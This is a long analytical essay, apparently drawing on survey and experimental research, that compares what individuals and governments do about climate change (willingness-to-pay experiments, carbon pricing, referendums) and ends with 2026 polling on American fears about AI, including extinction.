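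The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener thinks very rare and very large disasters are a separate kind of problem, which he called the "tragedy of the uncommons" in a 2016 article of that name. In the tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource by each taking too much, as Hauser and colleagues' players did. Wiener points out that societies often learn to solve that problem, because fisheries collapse and rivers turn foul often enough for people to see what went wrong. People can't learn in this way from a disaster that has never happened.

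He gives three reasons for neglect. People have no past examples to recall. They also become numb to very large numbers, so a million deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than a thousand. And the law deters badly, because a large enough disaster leaves no court to hear a case or nobody to bring one.

Liability can fail to deter a company from causing damage it could never pay for. If a company worth $10 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most 1% of the bill. The other 99% costs its owners nothing, so they have much too little financial reason to prevent the damage.

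Only the failure of deterrence is clearly a fault of institutions. Isolated individuals would also lack examples and feel numb, so those two problems would weaken their response too. If anything, institutions should cope with them better, since an agency can be told to work from calculations instead of vivid memories. Wiener's argument is a strong reason to expect societies to do too little about extreme risks, but a much weaker reason to expect them to do less than their members would separately.

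It also applies unequally to the two dangers. Climate change produces floods and heatwaves every year, and people can learn from them. No one would be left to learn from human extinction, though smaller AI failures might teach people something.

### When to expect more, and when less

The experiments suggest that the most important condition is whether one authority can bind everybody whose behaviour matters. All of Hauser and colleagues' pools survived when an authority could do this, but most were used up by the first group when none could, even though the people were just as decent. A society should therefore do more than its members would alone if its laws bind everyone who contributes to the danger and its own citizens receive most of the benefit. It helps if most citizens are already willing to do their share provided others do. Specialists and rules written in advance then make the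 response depend less on how brave people feel around others.

A group can do less than its members would if each faced the danger alone, as half the groups facing a 90% risk did. This is most likely where the parties are governments or companies that nobody can overrule. It is even more likely if they are unsure how much caution is enough, if those who would pay are few and well organised, and if the people in charge will have left before the benefit arrives.

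Climate change meets some of the conditions for institutions to do more than their members would alone, and some for them to do less. A national government can tax its own citizens' emissions, but most of the benefit goes to people abroad and later generations. We should therefore expect it to do more than its citizens do voluntarily, but less than they would accept under a worldwide rule. AI rules would have to bind far fewer parties, since a handful of companies build the most capable systems. But those companies compete in more than one country, and people disagree much more about whether the danger is real than they do about climate change.

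## Do governments do more about climate change than individuals do by choice?

European governments do more about climate change than their citizens do by choice. The answer is less clear for the world as a whole, because most emissions carry no price and many governments subsidise the fuels that cause them. The simplest comparison is between how much people will voluntarily give up to prevent a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions and how much governments charge for emitting one.

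### What people pay when the money is real

Löschel, Sturm and Vogt ran an experiment in March 2010 with 202 residents of Mannheim, Germany, which they describe in *The Demand for Climate Protection*. Each participant received €40 for taking part and could spend it on European Union emission permits, which the researchers then cancelled. Participants wrote down how much they would buy at each of five prices between €2 and €50 a tonne, and a random draw decided which price applied.

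Löschel and colleagues estimated that the mean willingness to pay was about €12 a tonne and the median was zero. Of the 202 participants, 41% bought nothing at any price. A typical group of Germans might have bought less, since 23% of the participants said they would vote for the Green Party, about twice its share in the previous state election.

The €12 mean is the average price per tonne that buyers paid. The researchers calculated it by dividing average spending (€3.37) by the average amount bought (283 kg), and people who bought nothing add nothing to either total. The mean would have been the same if another thousand people had taken part and all refused to buy.

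Purchases at prices between €12 and €20 a tonne are more useful, since that range included the market price that month (€12.87). In that range, the average participant bought 333 kg, about 3% of what the average German emitted in a year, and at least half of the answers were zero.

Other German experiments with real permits give similar results. For *Willingness to Pay for Voluntary Climate Action and Its Determinants*, Diederich and Goeschl (2014) recruited voting-age Germans online and had them choose between cutting EU emissions by one tonne and a cash prize, which varied at random from €2 to €100. In an early analysis of 2,440 participants, the mean willingness to pay was €6.30 and the median was zero or less. The later experiment on collective purchases, described above, had the highest median of the three, €5.

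All these people knew they were in a study. In *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, Rodemeier (2025) observed 255,376 visitors to a German online supermarket who did not know they were in one. In February 2020 the shop offered most of them a carbon offset, a payment towards planting trees that would absorb the emissions from their delivery. The basic offer was to offset 2.4 kg of carbon dioxide for 24 cents, or €100 a tonne, and 13.5% of the customers who saw it accepted.

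Customers may buy an offset without caring how much carbon it removes. To test whether they care, Rodemeier offered some customers a discount and others a larger offset for the same 24 cents. If an extra kilogram attracts as many buyers as a 2-cent discount, customers value that kilogram at about 2 cents, or €20 a tonne.

Cutting the price by three quarters raised the share of customers who bought the offset from 13.5% to 15.7%. Quadrupling the amount of carbon instead left the share almost unchanged, at 13.3%. On those figures, customers weren't willing to pay anything for the carbon itself. They apparently bought the offset for the good feeling of giving, which economists call *warm glow*.

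The share of customers who bought the quadrupled offset rose to 16.4% when the shop told them that it was paying for the extra carbon, and their estimated willingness to pay rose to €16 a tonne. Returning customers who saw offsets of different sizes also began to give some attention to the amount. Rodemeier used these repeat visits to separate the value people put on the carbon from warm glow and from their preference for sharing the cost with the shop, which gave his preferred estimate of €13 a tonne.

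These estimates come from decisions about a few cents. Rodemeier warns that people may value carbon differently when more is at stake, and cites a 2025 survey by Pace and colleagues in which willingness to pay rose much less than proportionally with the emissions prevented. If that is generally true, scaling up from a few kilograms to a tonne overstates what people would pay to prevent a tonne of emissions.

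Answers to hypothetical questions overstate willingness to pay by much more. When the shop later emailed its customers a survey, their answers implied they would pay €238 a tonne, about 15 times the highest estimate from actual purchases. Some of the difference may come from who chose to answer, but the survey would still be a poor guide to what these customers actually pay.

### The $450 experiment

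Americans were far more generous in a 2021 experiment with 8,000 adults, reported in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024). Participants divided $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets emissions. The full $450 was enough to offset a typical American's emissions for a year, which were about 16 tonnes, at a cost of about $28 a tonne.

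In the first wave of 2,000 people, the average gift was $225. Only 6% gave nothing, and 12% gave everything.

The experiment probably overstates what Americans would pay of their own money. The researchers carried out the decisions of only 25 randomly chosen people, so each participant had at most about a 1 in 80 chance of losing the money they gave away, and giving $225 cost them less than $3 on average. The $450 was also a windfall, and Andre and colleagues acknowledge that people may give such money away more easily. In Mannheim, where the invitation stressed that the €40 was payment for their time, participants spent an average of 8% of it on permits.

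Even at face value, the American gifts are not very large per tonne. A $225 gift from someone who emits 16 tonnes a year comes to about $14 per tonne, assuming they would give as much every year.

### What governments charge

Governments usually price emissions through a carbon tax or an emissions trading system, in which companies need a permit for each tonne they emit and can trade permits. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), there are now 87 such policies, which together cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne.

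The other 71% of emissions carry no such price. If $21 is the average over the emissions that do, the average over all emissions is

0.29 × $21 + 0.71 × $0 ≈ $6 a tonne.

This is a simple version of an emissions-weighted carbon price. Our World in Data's *Carbon price vs. share of global CO₂ emissions covered* (2026) uses a more careful version, which economists at the research institute Resources for the Future calculate from the carbon price on each fuel in each part of the economy.

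Carbon prices and the share of emissions they cover have both grown quickly. Prices have doubled over the past decade. In 2010, they applied to 7% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. The World Bank expects coverage to reach about a third of greenhouse gas emissions if several large emerging economies finish the schemes they are developing.

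The world average also combines very different regional prices. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*, a summary of the World Bank's full report, gives an average price of $68 a tonne in Europe and Central Asia. More than 85% of the world's carbon pricing revenue comes from that region.

The EU's trading system covers around 40% of the bloc's emissions. If we apply the regional price of $68 a tonne to those and assume the rest have no carbon price, the average over all emissions is roughly $27 a tonne. The real figure is probably higher, since several European countries also tax the carbon in heating and motor fuels.

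### The same comparison as a share of income

Carbon pricing raised just over $107 billion in 2025. That is about $13 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, or roughly 0.09% of world output of about $115 trillion. In Europe and Central Asia, which have some 900 million people, it raised about $100 per person.

Few people seem to give anything like that by choice. The supermarket's customers paid an average of 3.2 cents per delivery (13.5% of 24 cents), counting those who declined. At that rate, a household with weekly deliveries would pay about €1.70 a year. Some customers surely gave to climate causes in other ways that the shop had no record of.

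If people did what they tell pollsters, however, they would outdo their governments. If the 69% of people who told Gallup they would give 1% of their household income actually gave it, and their incomes were average, voluntary gifts would be about 0.7% of all household income, several times what carbon prices raise. The answer therefore depends on whether we count what people say they would give or what they actually pay, and what people buy in supermarkets is a good reason to count actual payments.

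Carbon tax revenue is a poor measure of sacrifice, though, because governments can spend it on schools or return it to taxpayers, whereas someone who cancels a permit doesn't get the money back. The price per tonne is a better comparison because it means nearly the same thing for a carbon tax as for a voluntary payment. A company facing a price of $68 has reason to make any cut in emissions that costs less than $68 a tonne, and a person willing to pay $18 will fund any cut that costs less than $18.

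### Would people pay more if everyone had to?

The low voluntary payments could mean that people care little about the climate, or that they care but see no point in paying alone, which is free riding or something close to it.

The Mannheim participants' answers suggest that many of those who refused to buy weren't indifferent to climate change. Across the whole sample, 64% were rather or very concerned about it, and 87% agreed that people still needed to do more to fight it. Among those who bought nothing, 52% said they didn't think a purchase would really reduce emissions, although the researchers had explained that it would, and 42% said they already behaved in a climate-conscious way. People gave these reasons after refusing, so some may have been excuses.

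A better test is whether people are willing to pay more when the payment is compulsory. Wiser (2005), in *Using Contingent Valuation to Explore Willingness to Pay for Renewable Energy*, asked some survey respondents about a voluntary payment for renewable energy and others about a payment that everyone would have to make. The published version (2007), based on answers from 1,574 US residents, reports some evidence that people would pay somewhat more under the compulsory scheme. Ivanova found the opposite in a survey in Queensland, Australia. Both surveys asked about hypothetical payments. Wiser also asked different people each question, so his results cannot show how many individuals would refuse to give voluntarily but accept a levy.

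The German experiment on collective purchases is stronger evidence because the money was real. People were more likely to buy permits when the decision bound their whole group. According to *Revealed Preferences for Climate Protection when the Purely Individual Perspective is Relaxed*, those who could only buy for themselves had expectations about other people's purchases that were consistent with free riding.

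Even so, the mean in that experiment was only €11 a tonne across all its conditions, compared with the €238 that people claim in surveys. Free riding therefore seems to explain some of the low payments, but probably not most of the gap between the two figures. The experiment may understate the effect of free riding, however, because almost all the benefit of a small group's permits goes to people outside the group. A member who wouldn't pay alone has little more reason to pay with the group, but would have a much better reason under a law that bound a whole continent.

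Rodemeier's email survey comes closest to asking the same people about both kinds of payment. Of the respondents, 67% supported a carbon tax. Only 6% of supporters said they would pay nothing voluntarily to offset emissions, compared with 32% of opponents. People who won't pay by choice are also more likely to oppose being made to pay, so low concern must be part of the explanation.

But far more customers supported a tax than bought the offset when the shop offered it. Free riding would produce that difference, and so would the fact that supporting a tax in a survey costs nothing. The survey can't separate these explanations, particularly because respondents had volunteered. Free riding also doesn't explain why about 45% of the tax's opponents said they would voluntarily pay €20 a tonne or more. They apparently objected to the tax, not to paying.

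### Does embarrassment keep payments low?

Two of these experiments give little support to another possible explanation for low voluntary payments, the embarrassment and mutual misjudgement that Yudkowsky describes.

In Mannheim, 67 of the participants knew in advance that they could get a certificate stating their name and how much they had bought. They bought significantly more than the others. If people were ashamed to be seen worrying about the climate, the certificate should have been worthless to them or even put them off buying. The test is imperfect because nobody had to show the certificate to anyone, and people who bought nothing could stay anonymous. Still, it suggests that paying to protect the climate was something to be proud of in a German city in 2010.

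Andre and colleagues found that Americans underestimate each other's willingness to act on global warming. In the first wave of their survey, 79% said that people in the US should try to fight global warming, but the average guess was 61%. Participants in a later study also underestimated real donations, guessing that people in the first wave had given an average of $128 to a climate charity, when the true average was $225.

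The researchers then told some participants in the second wave the true figures before they decided how much to give. Those who learned that 79% thought people should fight global warming gave $16 more than those who learned nothing. Others, who learned that 62% said they were trying to fight it, gave $12 more. The increases were concentrated among people who had underestimated the true figure, as we would expect if correcting their estimates led them to give more.

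So misjudging others does reduce what people give, and this is better evidence than the correlations in the survey of 125 countries. But the increases were small, at 6.3% and 4.7%. Even the larger one would raise what the supermarket's customers were willing to pay from €13 a tonne to only about €14. Andre and colleagues also measured the effect only minutes after people had read the figures. People might forget the figures within a week, or they might give more after hearing the same thing from friends for years.

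### Subsidies, regulations and petrol taxes

Governments put a price on carbon, but they also subsidize fossil fuels, which makes emissions cheaper. The world's average carbon price of $6 a tonne, applied to roughly 55 billion tonnes a year, amounts to a charge of about $330 billion. Governments collect only about a third of that, mainly because they give many permits away. Estimates of fossil fuel subsidies vary widely depending on what economists count, but they are commonly several hundred billion dollars a year. Subsidies could therefore cancel out the entire average carbon price.

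Regulation has the opposite effect. Suppose a building code makes a homeowner spend an extra €500 on insulation that prevents five tonnes of emissions over its life. Ignoring savings on heating, the rule costs €100 a tonne, but it adds nothing to the average carbon price of $6. The $6 also leaves out vehicle efficiency rules and renewable energy requirements. A full account would include all these rules, which would probably raise the European figure more than most others.

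Petrol taxes are harder to classify. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, so a fairly typical western European duty of 60 cents a litre works out at about €257 a tonne. This is many times the average willingness to pay in any of the German experiments. But governments taxed petrol to raise money long before they worried about the climate, so most of the duty isn't a response to climate change. Governments likewise subsidise fuel to keep it cheap, not to affect the climate, so if we count the taxes, we should count the subsidies too.

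### Who does more?

The table sets the main figures side by side, with euros converted at about $1.15. It leaves out subsidies, regulation and petrol duty.

| Who pays | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|
| Median participant in Mannheim and in Diederich and Goeschl's experiment | 0 |
| Average German, estimates from real payments | 0 to 18 |
| Average American in the $450 experiment, per tonne emitted in a year | 14 |
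| EU, carbon price averaged over all emissions | about 27 |
| World, carbon price averaged over all emissions | about 6 |

In the EU, governments charge at least one and a half times as much for carbon emissions as the average German was willing to pay, and far more than the median German was. The data on willingness to pay are older than the prices, and Germans may have become more generous since 2020. But even if the highest estimate was right, average willingness to pay would have had to rise by half to match the prices.

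The world average of $6 can't fairly be compared with the German estimates, several of which are higher, because Germans are much richer than most people. Nobody has measured in the same way what people in India or Nigeria would pay for a tonne, and they might well pay less than $6. We can't say with confidence that the world's governments together do more than people would by choice, particularly after subtracting subsidies.

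Among rich countries, the United States is the one where it is least clear that the government does more than individuals would by choice. It has no national carbon price, only state schemes that cover a small share of its emissions. If Americans would give $14 a tonne, they might be doing more than their government. But the $14 is almost certainly too high, and counting the value of federal regulations and clean energy subsidies could reverse the comparison.

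A government's lead over its citizens can also shrink, as it did in Canada. The country ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025, which was the main reason the world's carbon tax revenue fell by 20% that year. Higher revenue from emissions trading systems more than made up for the drop. Compared with what individuals do voluntarily, Grace's side has the stronger argument wherever governments have put a substantial price on carbon and kept it, so far mostly in Europe.

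## Do governments do as much about climate change as their citizens ask?

Most people say in surveys that they want their governments to do more about climate change. But in referendums, where the result can raise voters' own bills, they have more often refused to go beyond existing policy.

### What people ask for in surveys

Andre and colleagues found that 89% of people across 125 countries wanted more political action on global warming. Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) compares this with a survey of 59,000 people in 63 countries by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, in which support for nine climate policies averaged 72%. The lowest national average was 59%. But the policies ranged from carbon taxes to electric car chargers and forest protection, so average support can be high even if the expensive ones are unpopular.

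More recent American figures are lower but still majorities. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2025 survey of 990 registered voters, in which 74% supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, 66% supported moving the whole economy to clean energy by 2050, and 60% said Congress should do more about global warming.

None of these proposals mentions a cost to the person answering. When Andre and colleagues asked people whether they would give 1% of their income, 69% worldwide said yes, but only 48% did in both the United States and Britain. Support also falls when projects are local. In the November survey, 75% of American voters favoured generating wind and solar power on public land, but only 57% wanted solar farms in their own area, 53% wind farms, and 48% power lines there to carry the electricity.

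Some of the support is also for policies people have barely heard of. Only 2% of the voters had heard even a moderate amount about the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, a Republican bill to charge for the carbon emitted in making imported goods. After reading a short description, 78% supported it. Their support may well have been sincere, but most had never heard anyone argue against the bill or point out that it could raise prices.

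An OECD survey of 40,000 people in 20 countries, described by Our World in Data, found that people were more likely to support a climate policy if they thought it would cut emissions, wouldn't leave them worse off and wouldn't fall hardest on the poor. The researchers also showed some people a video about the damage from climate change, others a video about how particular policies work, and a third group both. The video about damage raised support least, which suggests that viewers needed to hear about the remedy more than the danger, and that too little alarm isn't the main obstacle to support.

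A survey in 13 EU countries, led by Keith Smith of ETH Zurich, also found many people whose support isn't settled. *Climate policies* (2026), a summary of the findings, sorts the public into supporters, opponents, neutrals and a "conditional middle", and treats this last group as the swing voters who decide what is politically possible.

Climate change also ranks low against other issues. Leiserowitz and colleagues asked 990 American voters to rate 25 issues for the 2026 congressional elections, and 35% called global warming very important, which put it 24th. Only 1% picked it as the single most important issue, compared with 18% for protecting democracy and 16% for the cost of living, the top two. The voters chose from a list, so the result probably overstates how many would name climate change unprompted.

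The 74% can sincerely want the government to regulate carbon dioxide and still rank the issue low because they care more about things like the rent. A politician can probably ignore their view on carbon without losing their votes.

### What people vote for

A referendum is a better test of demand than a survey, because the result can change the law. It is also a better test of Yudkowsky's explanation, because the vote is secret. If people ask for too little in public because they fear looking alarmist, they should ask for more in a voting booth.

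Switzerland, the German city-state of Hamburg and the American state of Washington have all held votes on climate policy in the past decade.

| Vote | What a yes would do | Result | Compared with the legislature, voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2016 | Tax carbon and cut other taxes | 59% no | refused to go further |
| Washington, 2018 | Charge a carbon fee and spend it on clean energy and other projects | 57% no | refused to go further |
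| Switzerland, June 2021 | Approve the CO2 Act that parliament had passed | 52% no | wanted less |
| Switzerland, June 2023 | Approve the climate law that parliament had passed | 59% yes | agreed |
| Washington, 2024 | Repeal the state's carbon market | 62% no | agreed |
| Switzerland, February 2025 | Make the economy respect environmental limits within ten years | 70% no | refused to go further |
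| Hamburg, October 2025 | Reach climate neutrality by 2040 instead of 2045 | 53% yes | wanted more |
| Switzerland, November 2025 | Tax very large inheritances to pay for climate policy | 78% no | refused to go further |

Voters went further than their legislature in only one of the eight votes. In two they kept what the legislature had done, in four they declined to go further, and in one they rejected a law for going too far.

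Parliament wrote both Swiss laws to cut emissions, but people could see what the first would cost them. The 2021 act would have added up to 12 centimes to a litre of petrol and 30 to 120 francs to an air ticket, and allowed a higher levy on heating oil. The 2023 law set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and offered subsidies for replacing old heating systems, with no new taxes. Other things changed between the votes, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise in energy prices that followed, so we can't attribute the whole 11-point rise in support to the difference in cost. The rise does, however, fit the survey results.

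These votes don't show that legislatures do as much as people want. A referendum offers only two choices, and voters may dislike both. Suppose a voter wants a carbon price of 20, the current price is zero and the proposal is 50. If they dislike a price that is too high as much as one that is too low, they will vote no, because 20 is closer to zero than to 50. The proposals rejected in Switzerland in 2025 came from the youth wings of the Greens and the Social Democrats, and went far beyond anything parliament was considering. Voters could reject them and still want a good deal more than the present law requires.

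The same reasoning gives inconsistent results for Washington. The carbon fee on the ballot in 2018 would have started at $15 a tonne, so its defeat implies that the middle voter wanted a price below about $7.50. By the autumn of 2024, permits in the state's carbon market cost roughly $30 a tonne, so the majority for keeping the market implies that the middle voter wanted at least $15. Many voters probably prefer whatever policy is already in force, especially once it pays for things they use, though perhaps their views changed that much in six years. If voters do favour existing policy, a legislature that acts first can win approval afterwards for a policy that voters would have refused to start.

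Campaign spending also influenced the results. Opponents of the 2018 fee spent more than $30 million, most of it from oil companies. A small group with a lot to lose can afford such a campaign. Voters in one state or a small country may also reject a charge because most of the benefit goes elsewhere, even if they would accept it under a worldwide rule. The referendums measure demand for acting first or alone, which is probably weaker than demand for acting together.

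The votes are evidence against one version of Yudkowsky's explanation, in which people know they are worried but hide it, because those people should have voted yes in a secret ballot. The votes are weaker evidence against the version in which other people's calm has convinced them that there is little to worry about, since they would then sincerely vote no.

### Do people know what others want?

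On the policy-demand baseline, Yudkowsky's side also depends on people underestimating how many others agree with them. Americans seem to do this. In a 2022 study by Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, cited by Our World in Data, Americans guessed that 37% to 43% of the public supported various climate policies, when surveys put the true figures at 66% to 80%. Another study found the same mistake among influential people in the United States and China, including decision-makers. Politicians who make this mistake will see less reason to act.

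But the guesses are close to how people voted in Washington State, one of the more liberal states, where 41% supported a carbon tax in 2016 and 43% a carbon fee in 2018. Americans who guess that about 40% of the country supports climate policy may underestimate the support people express in polls but be roughly right about how they would vote on a costly proposal. The comparison is loose, because the study covered several policies and Washington voted on two.

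### Does policy follow opinion?

Political scientists have tested whether governments respond when public demand changes. They usually count the policies a government adopts each year, then use regression to see whether it adopts more when public support is higher or rising, controlling for factors such as wealth and the party in power.

Responsiveness measures whether policy and opinion move in the same direction, which they can do while staying far apart. Suppose citizens want a carbon price of 60 and the government charges 10, and five years later they want 80 and it charges 30. Both prices rose by 20, so the government looks responsive, but its price is still 50 too low. A government that kept its price at 60 while the price people wanted drifted between 55 and 65 would look unresponsive, even though it was never more than 5 away from what they wanted. To test whether governments do what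 citizens want, researchers have to ask people about a specific policy and check whether it is in force.

*Public opinion and environmental policy output* (Anderson, Böhmelt and Ward, 2017) studied European democracies between 1974 and 2015. Survey respondents rated the importance of fighting pollution and protecting nature on a scale from 1 to 4, and the paper compared the yearly change in each country's average rating with the number of new national renewable energy policies. The average country adopted 0.87 of these policies a year. A one-point rise in the average rating was associated with 0.30 to 0.35 more policies that year.

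One point is a large shift on a scale only three points wide. A more typical shift of one standard deviation (0.47 points) goes with about 0.35 × 0.47 ≈ 0.16 extra policies. The paper also reports, from a second model, that a one-point rise adds 1.33 policies, but this seems to be a slip. That model's coefficient is 0.284, so a one-point rise *multiplies* the expected number of policies by e^0.284 ≈ 1.33. This is an increase of a third, or about 0.3 policies for the average country, which agrees well with the paper's other estimates.

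The opinion data also include suspiciously large changes. The predicted number of policies ranges from 0.79 for the largest fall in opinion to 1.56 for the largest rise. At 0.35 policies per point, those two changes are about 2.2 points apart, so at least one country's average must have moved by more than a point in a single year, as if everybody had gone from calling the problem "very important" to calling it "important". Real opinion hardly ever moves that much. Anderson and colleagues had to combine two differently worded questions, and the jumps may come from switching between them. Random errors of this kind would usually make the link between opinion and policy look weaker than it is, so the true effect could be larger.

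Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer (2021), in *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?*, looked at climate policy itself in the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain from 1995 to 2010. They had too few comparable surveys, so they read two newspapers in each country and counted statements for and against more climate action, leaving out those by members of the government. Their opinion score is

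(statements for − statements against) ÷ all statements.

A swing from evenly balanced statements (a score of 0) to entirely favourable ones (a score of 1) was associated with 4.5 additional policies in a year, and with somewhat more in most of the other models. Real swings are smaller. If the favourable share of statements rose from 60% to 70%, the score would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, which predicts 0.9 extra policies (0.2 × 4.5). Cabinets with half their posts held by left-wing parties also adopted about two more policies a year than cabinets with none.

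The statements in these newspapers often came from scientists, businesses and campaign groups, so Schaffer and colleagues may have mainly measured how governments respond to organised voices rather than to the average citizen. Statements favourable to climate action outnumbered unfavourable ones throughout the period in all six countries, including Canada and the United States, which Schaffer and colleagues chose as examples of weaker climate performance.

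American states provide the best evidence on salience. *The importance of salience* (Bromley-Trujillo and Poe, 2018) compared how many of nine climate policies each state adopted between 2004 and 2010. It measured opinion by the share of residents who saw climate change as a problem, and salience by how often people searched Google for environmental problems, which takes a little effort. An increase from the lowest share to the highest predicted less than half an extra policy a year, while an increase from Delaware's search level, the lowest, to New York's, the highest, predicted 1.5 extra policies a year.

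Membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, was even more strongly associated with policy adoption. The difference in membership between Mississippi, which had the fewest members per resident, and Oregon, which had the most, was associated with almost two extra policies a year. States with a Republican majority in either chamber adopted fewer policies.

Some people may have searched because they saw news about legislation. When Bromley-Trujillo and Poe used the previous year's searches, the effect fell from 1.5 policies to one. Most of the variation was also between states, and states such as New York and Delaware differ in many ways besides what people search for. The results still fit the surveys. People who say climate change is a problem have little influence unless they also pay attention to it or join something.

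All three studies count policies, so a labelling scheme for fridges can get the same weight as a carbon tax. The studies give fairly good evidence that governments move in the same direction as the public, but almost no evidence about whether governments go far enough.

### Why "more" doesn't say how much

There is a further problem with the 89% who want more action. In Wlezien (1995), *The Public as Thermostat*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien treats the public as a device that signals when policy is too cold or too hot and stops once it is about right. In symbols,

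R = P\* − P,

where P\* is the level of policy people prefer, P is the level they have, and R is how much more they ask for. Surveys usually measure R. If people want a carbon price of 30 in a country that charges 10, and 80 in a country that charges 60, R is 20 in both. The second country is doing six times as much, and its citizens sound just as dissatisfied.

Wlezien tested the model on American government spending between 1977 and 1991. Each year, interviewers asked people whether the country was spending "too much", "too little" or "about the right amount" on areas such as defence, health and the environment. He subtracted the percentage who answered "too much" from the percentage who answered "too little". When Congress voted more money, the difference fell, at least for defence and across a group of five social programmes that included the environment. So people seem to notice roughly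 what the government is doing and adjust what they ask for.

Taken at face value, the 89% figure means that governments do less than the median person wants, but it doesn't show how much less. A government that always did slightly less than its citizens wanted could face a large majority for "more" every year. Demand for more can also fall because a government has acted. In Britain, 82% of people were concerned about global warming in 2005–06, and 60% were in the early 2010s, after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act of 2008. The public may have felt that the government was now dealing with the problem. Our World in Data suggests another explanation, that the financial crisis drew attention away from the climate, and a survey of concern can't distinguish the two.

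Schaffer and colleagues found a similar hint in Italy, where opinion in the newspapers became less favourable in 2008 after a year of many new policies. But they also found that countries that had adopted more policies of one type tended to adopt more of that type later, so satisfying demand doesn't necessarily stop a government from doing more.

Researchers disagree about how widely the model applies. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* argues that it fits issues on which the parties disagree, where a change of government changes the policies people expect, but not slow shifts in a society's values or issues on which the parties agree. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Thermostatic Response* argues that American attitudes to race are really changing but that opinion on climate change probably isn't. On that view, rises and falls in American demand for climate policy reflect who is president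 more than what people have come to want.

### The American reversals of 2025 and 2026

Recent American policy is the clearest case of a government moving away from what majorities say they want. In January 2025 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the main international climate treaty, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 Congress voted to end tax credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars earlier than planned. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles.

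In the November 2025 survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues, 64% of registered voters opposed leaving the Paris Agreement. 74% wanted carbon dioxide regulated as a pollutant, including 76% of liberal and moderate Republicans and 45% of conservative Republicans. The Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) found that 77% of Americans said there was solid evidence of rising temperatures, the highest share since the survey began in 2008.

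On the treaty and on regulation, the administration moved policy away from what the majority said they wanted. Offshore drilling was different, because voters split almost evenly, with 49% in favour of drilling for more oil and gas. If people wanted more climate action than they had in 2024, cutting it back widened the gap between policy and public opinion, whatever its size was before.

The best argument that the reversals were democratic is that they followed an election. Trump had already taken the country out of the Paris Agreement in his first term, and voters who cared could have voted against him in 2024, but most had other priorities. Only 8% of Republicans said global warming would be very important to their vote in 2026. Among liberal and moderate Republicans, the group most likely to disagree with the president on regulation, 81% said a candidate's position on renewable energy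 wouldn't decide their vote.

Some voters do treat climate change as decisive, and most of them favour action. Among voters asked about candidates for Congress, 28% said they would support only one who favoured more renewable energy, and 7% only one who favoured less. But the first group included 58% of liberal Democrats, who were unlikely to vote for a Republican anyway, so the threat of losing their votes has little effect on Republican politicians.

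This argument helps explain why the administration could make the reversals without losing too much support, but it is weaker evidence that people wanted them. An election combines dozens of issues, so someone who votes on the cost of living hasn't asked for a weaker climate policy. The American government was already doing less about climate change than its citizens asked, and the gap then widened.

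Under the thermostat model, demand for action should now rise. There was little sign of this by November 2025, when 35% of voters called global warming very important to their vote, down from 39% in 2024 and 43% in 2020. But people can want the government to do more about global warming without letting the issue decide their vote. Much of the change in policy was also recent or still to come, so public opinion may not have had time to respond.

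Embarrassment is unlikely to explain the reversals, because the politicians responsible opposed climate policy openly and had campaigned on doing so. Social pressure may do more to explain why the majority did so little in response. Only 10% of registered voters had contacted an official about global warming in the past year, but 30% said they would if someone they liked and respected asked them to. For signing a petition, the figures were 19% and 54%. People overstate what they would do, but if a third of the additional 20% of voters followed through, the number contacting officials would rise by about two thirds without anyone becoming more worried about global warming.

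## How worried are individuals about AI, and what do they do about it?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want more rules for it. Between a quarter and three quarters fear that it could end humanity, depending on how the question is worded. But few count AI among the issues that matter most to them, and most have used it.

### What people worry about

McClain and Park (2026) found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is rising among young adults. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of respondents thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

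Much of this concern is about jobs and deepfakes rather than catastrophe. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 adult citizens conducted between 31 March and 2 April, found that 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (misleading fake video and audio), 45% about AI replacing jobs, and only 18% about AI ending the human race.

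### How many people fear extinction?

Another 27% in the YouGov poll were somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", bringing the total who were concerned to 45%. Other pollsters asked about the same fear in different words and got very different results.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people about their concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A poll for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), let people choose between several levels of risk. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports how many registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Earlier in the year, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without mentioning AI.

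| What people said | Who answered | When (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | US adults | September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (The Blaze) | 2,064 US adults | 13–15 September | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 1,099 US citizens | 31 March – 2 April | 45% |
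| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | Americans | early in the year | 41% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI (The Pulse of NH) | US adults | October | 33% |
| Likely that AI will make humanity extinct (The Argument) | 3,008 registered voters | 29 May – 3 June | 27% |

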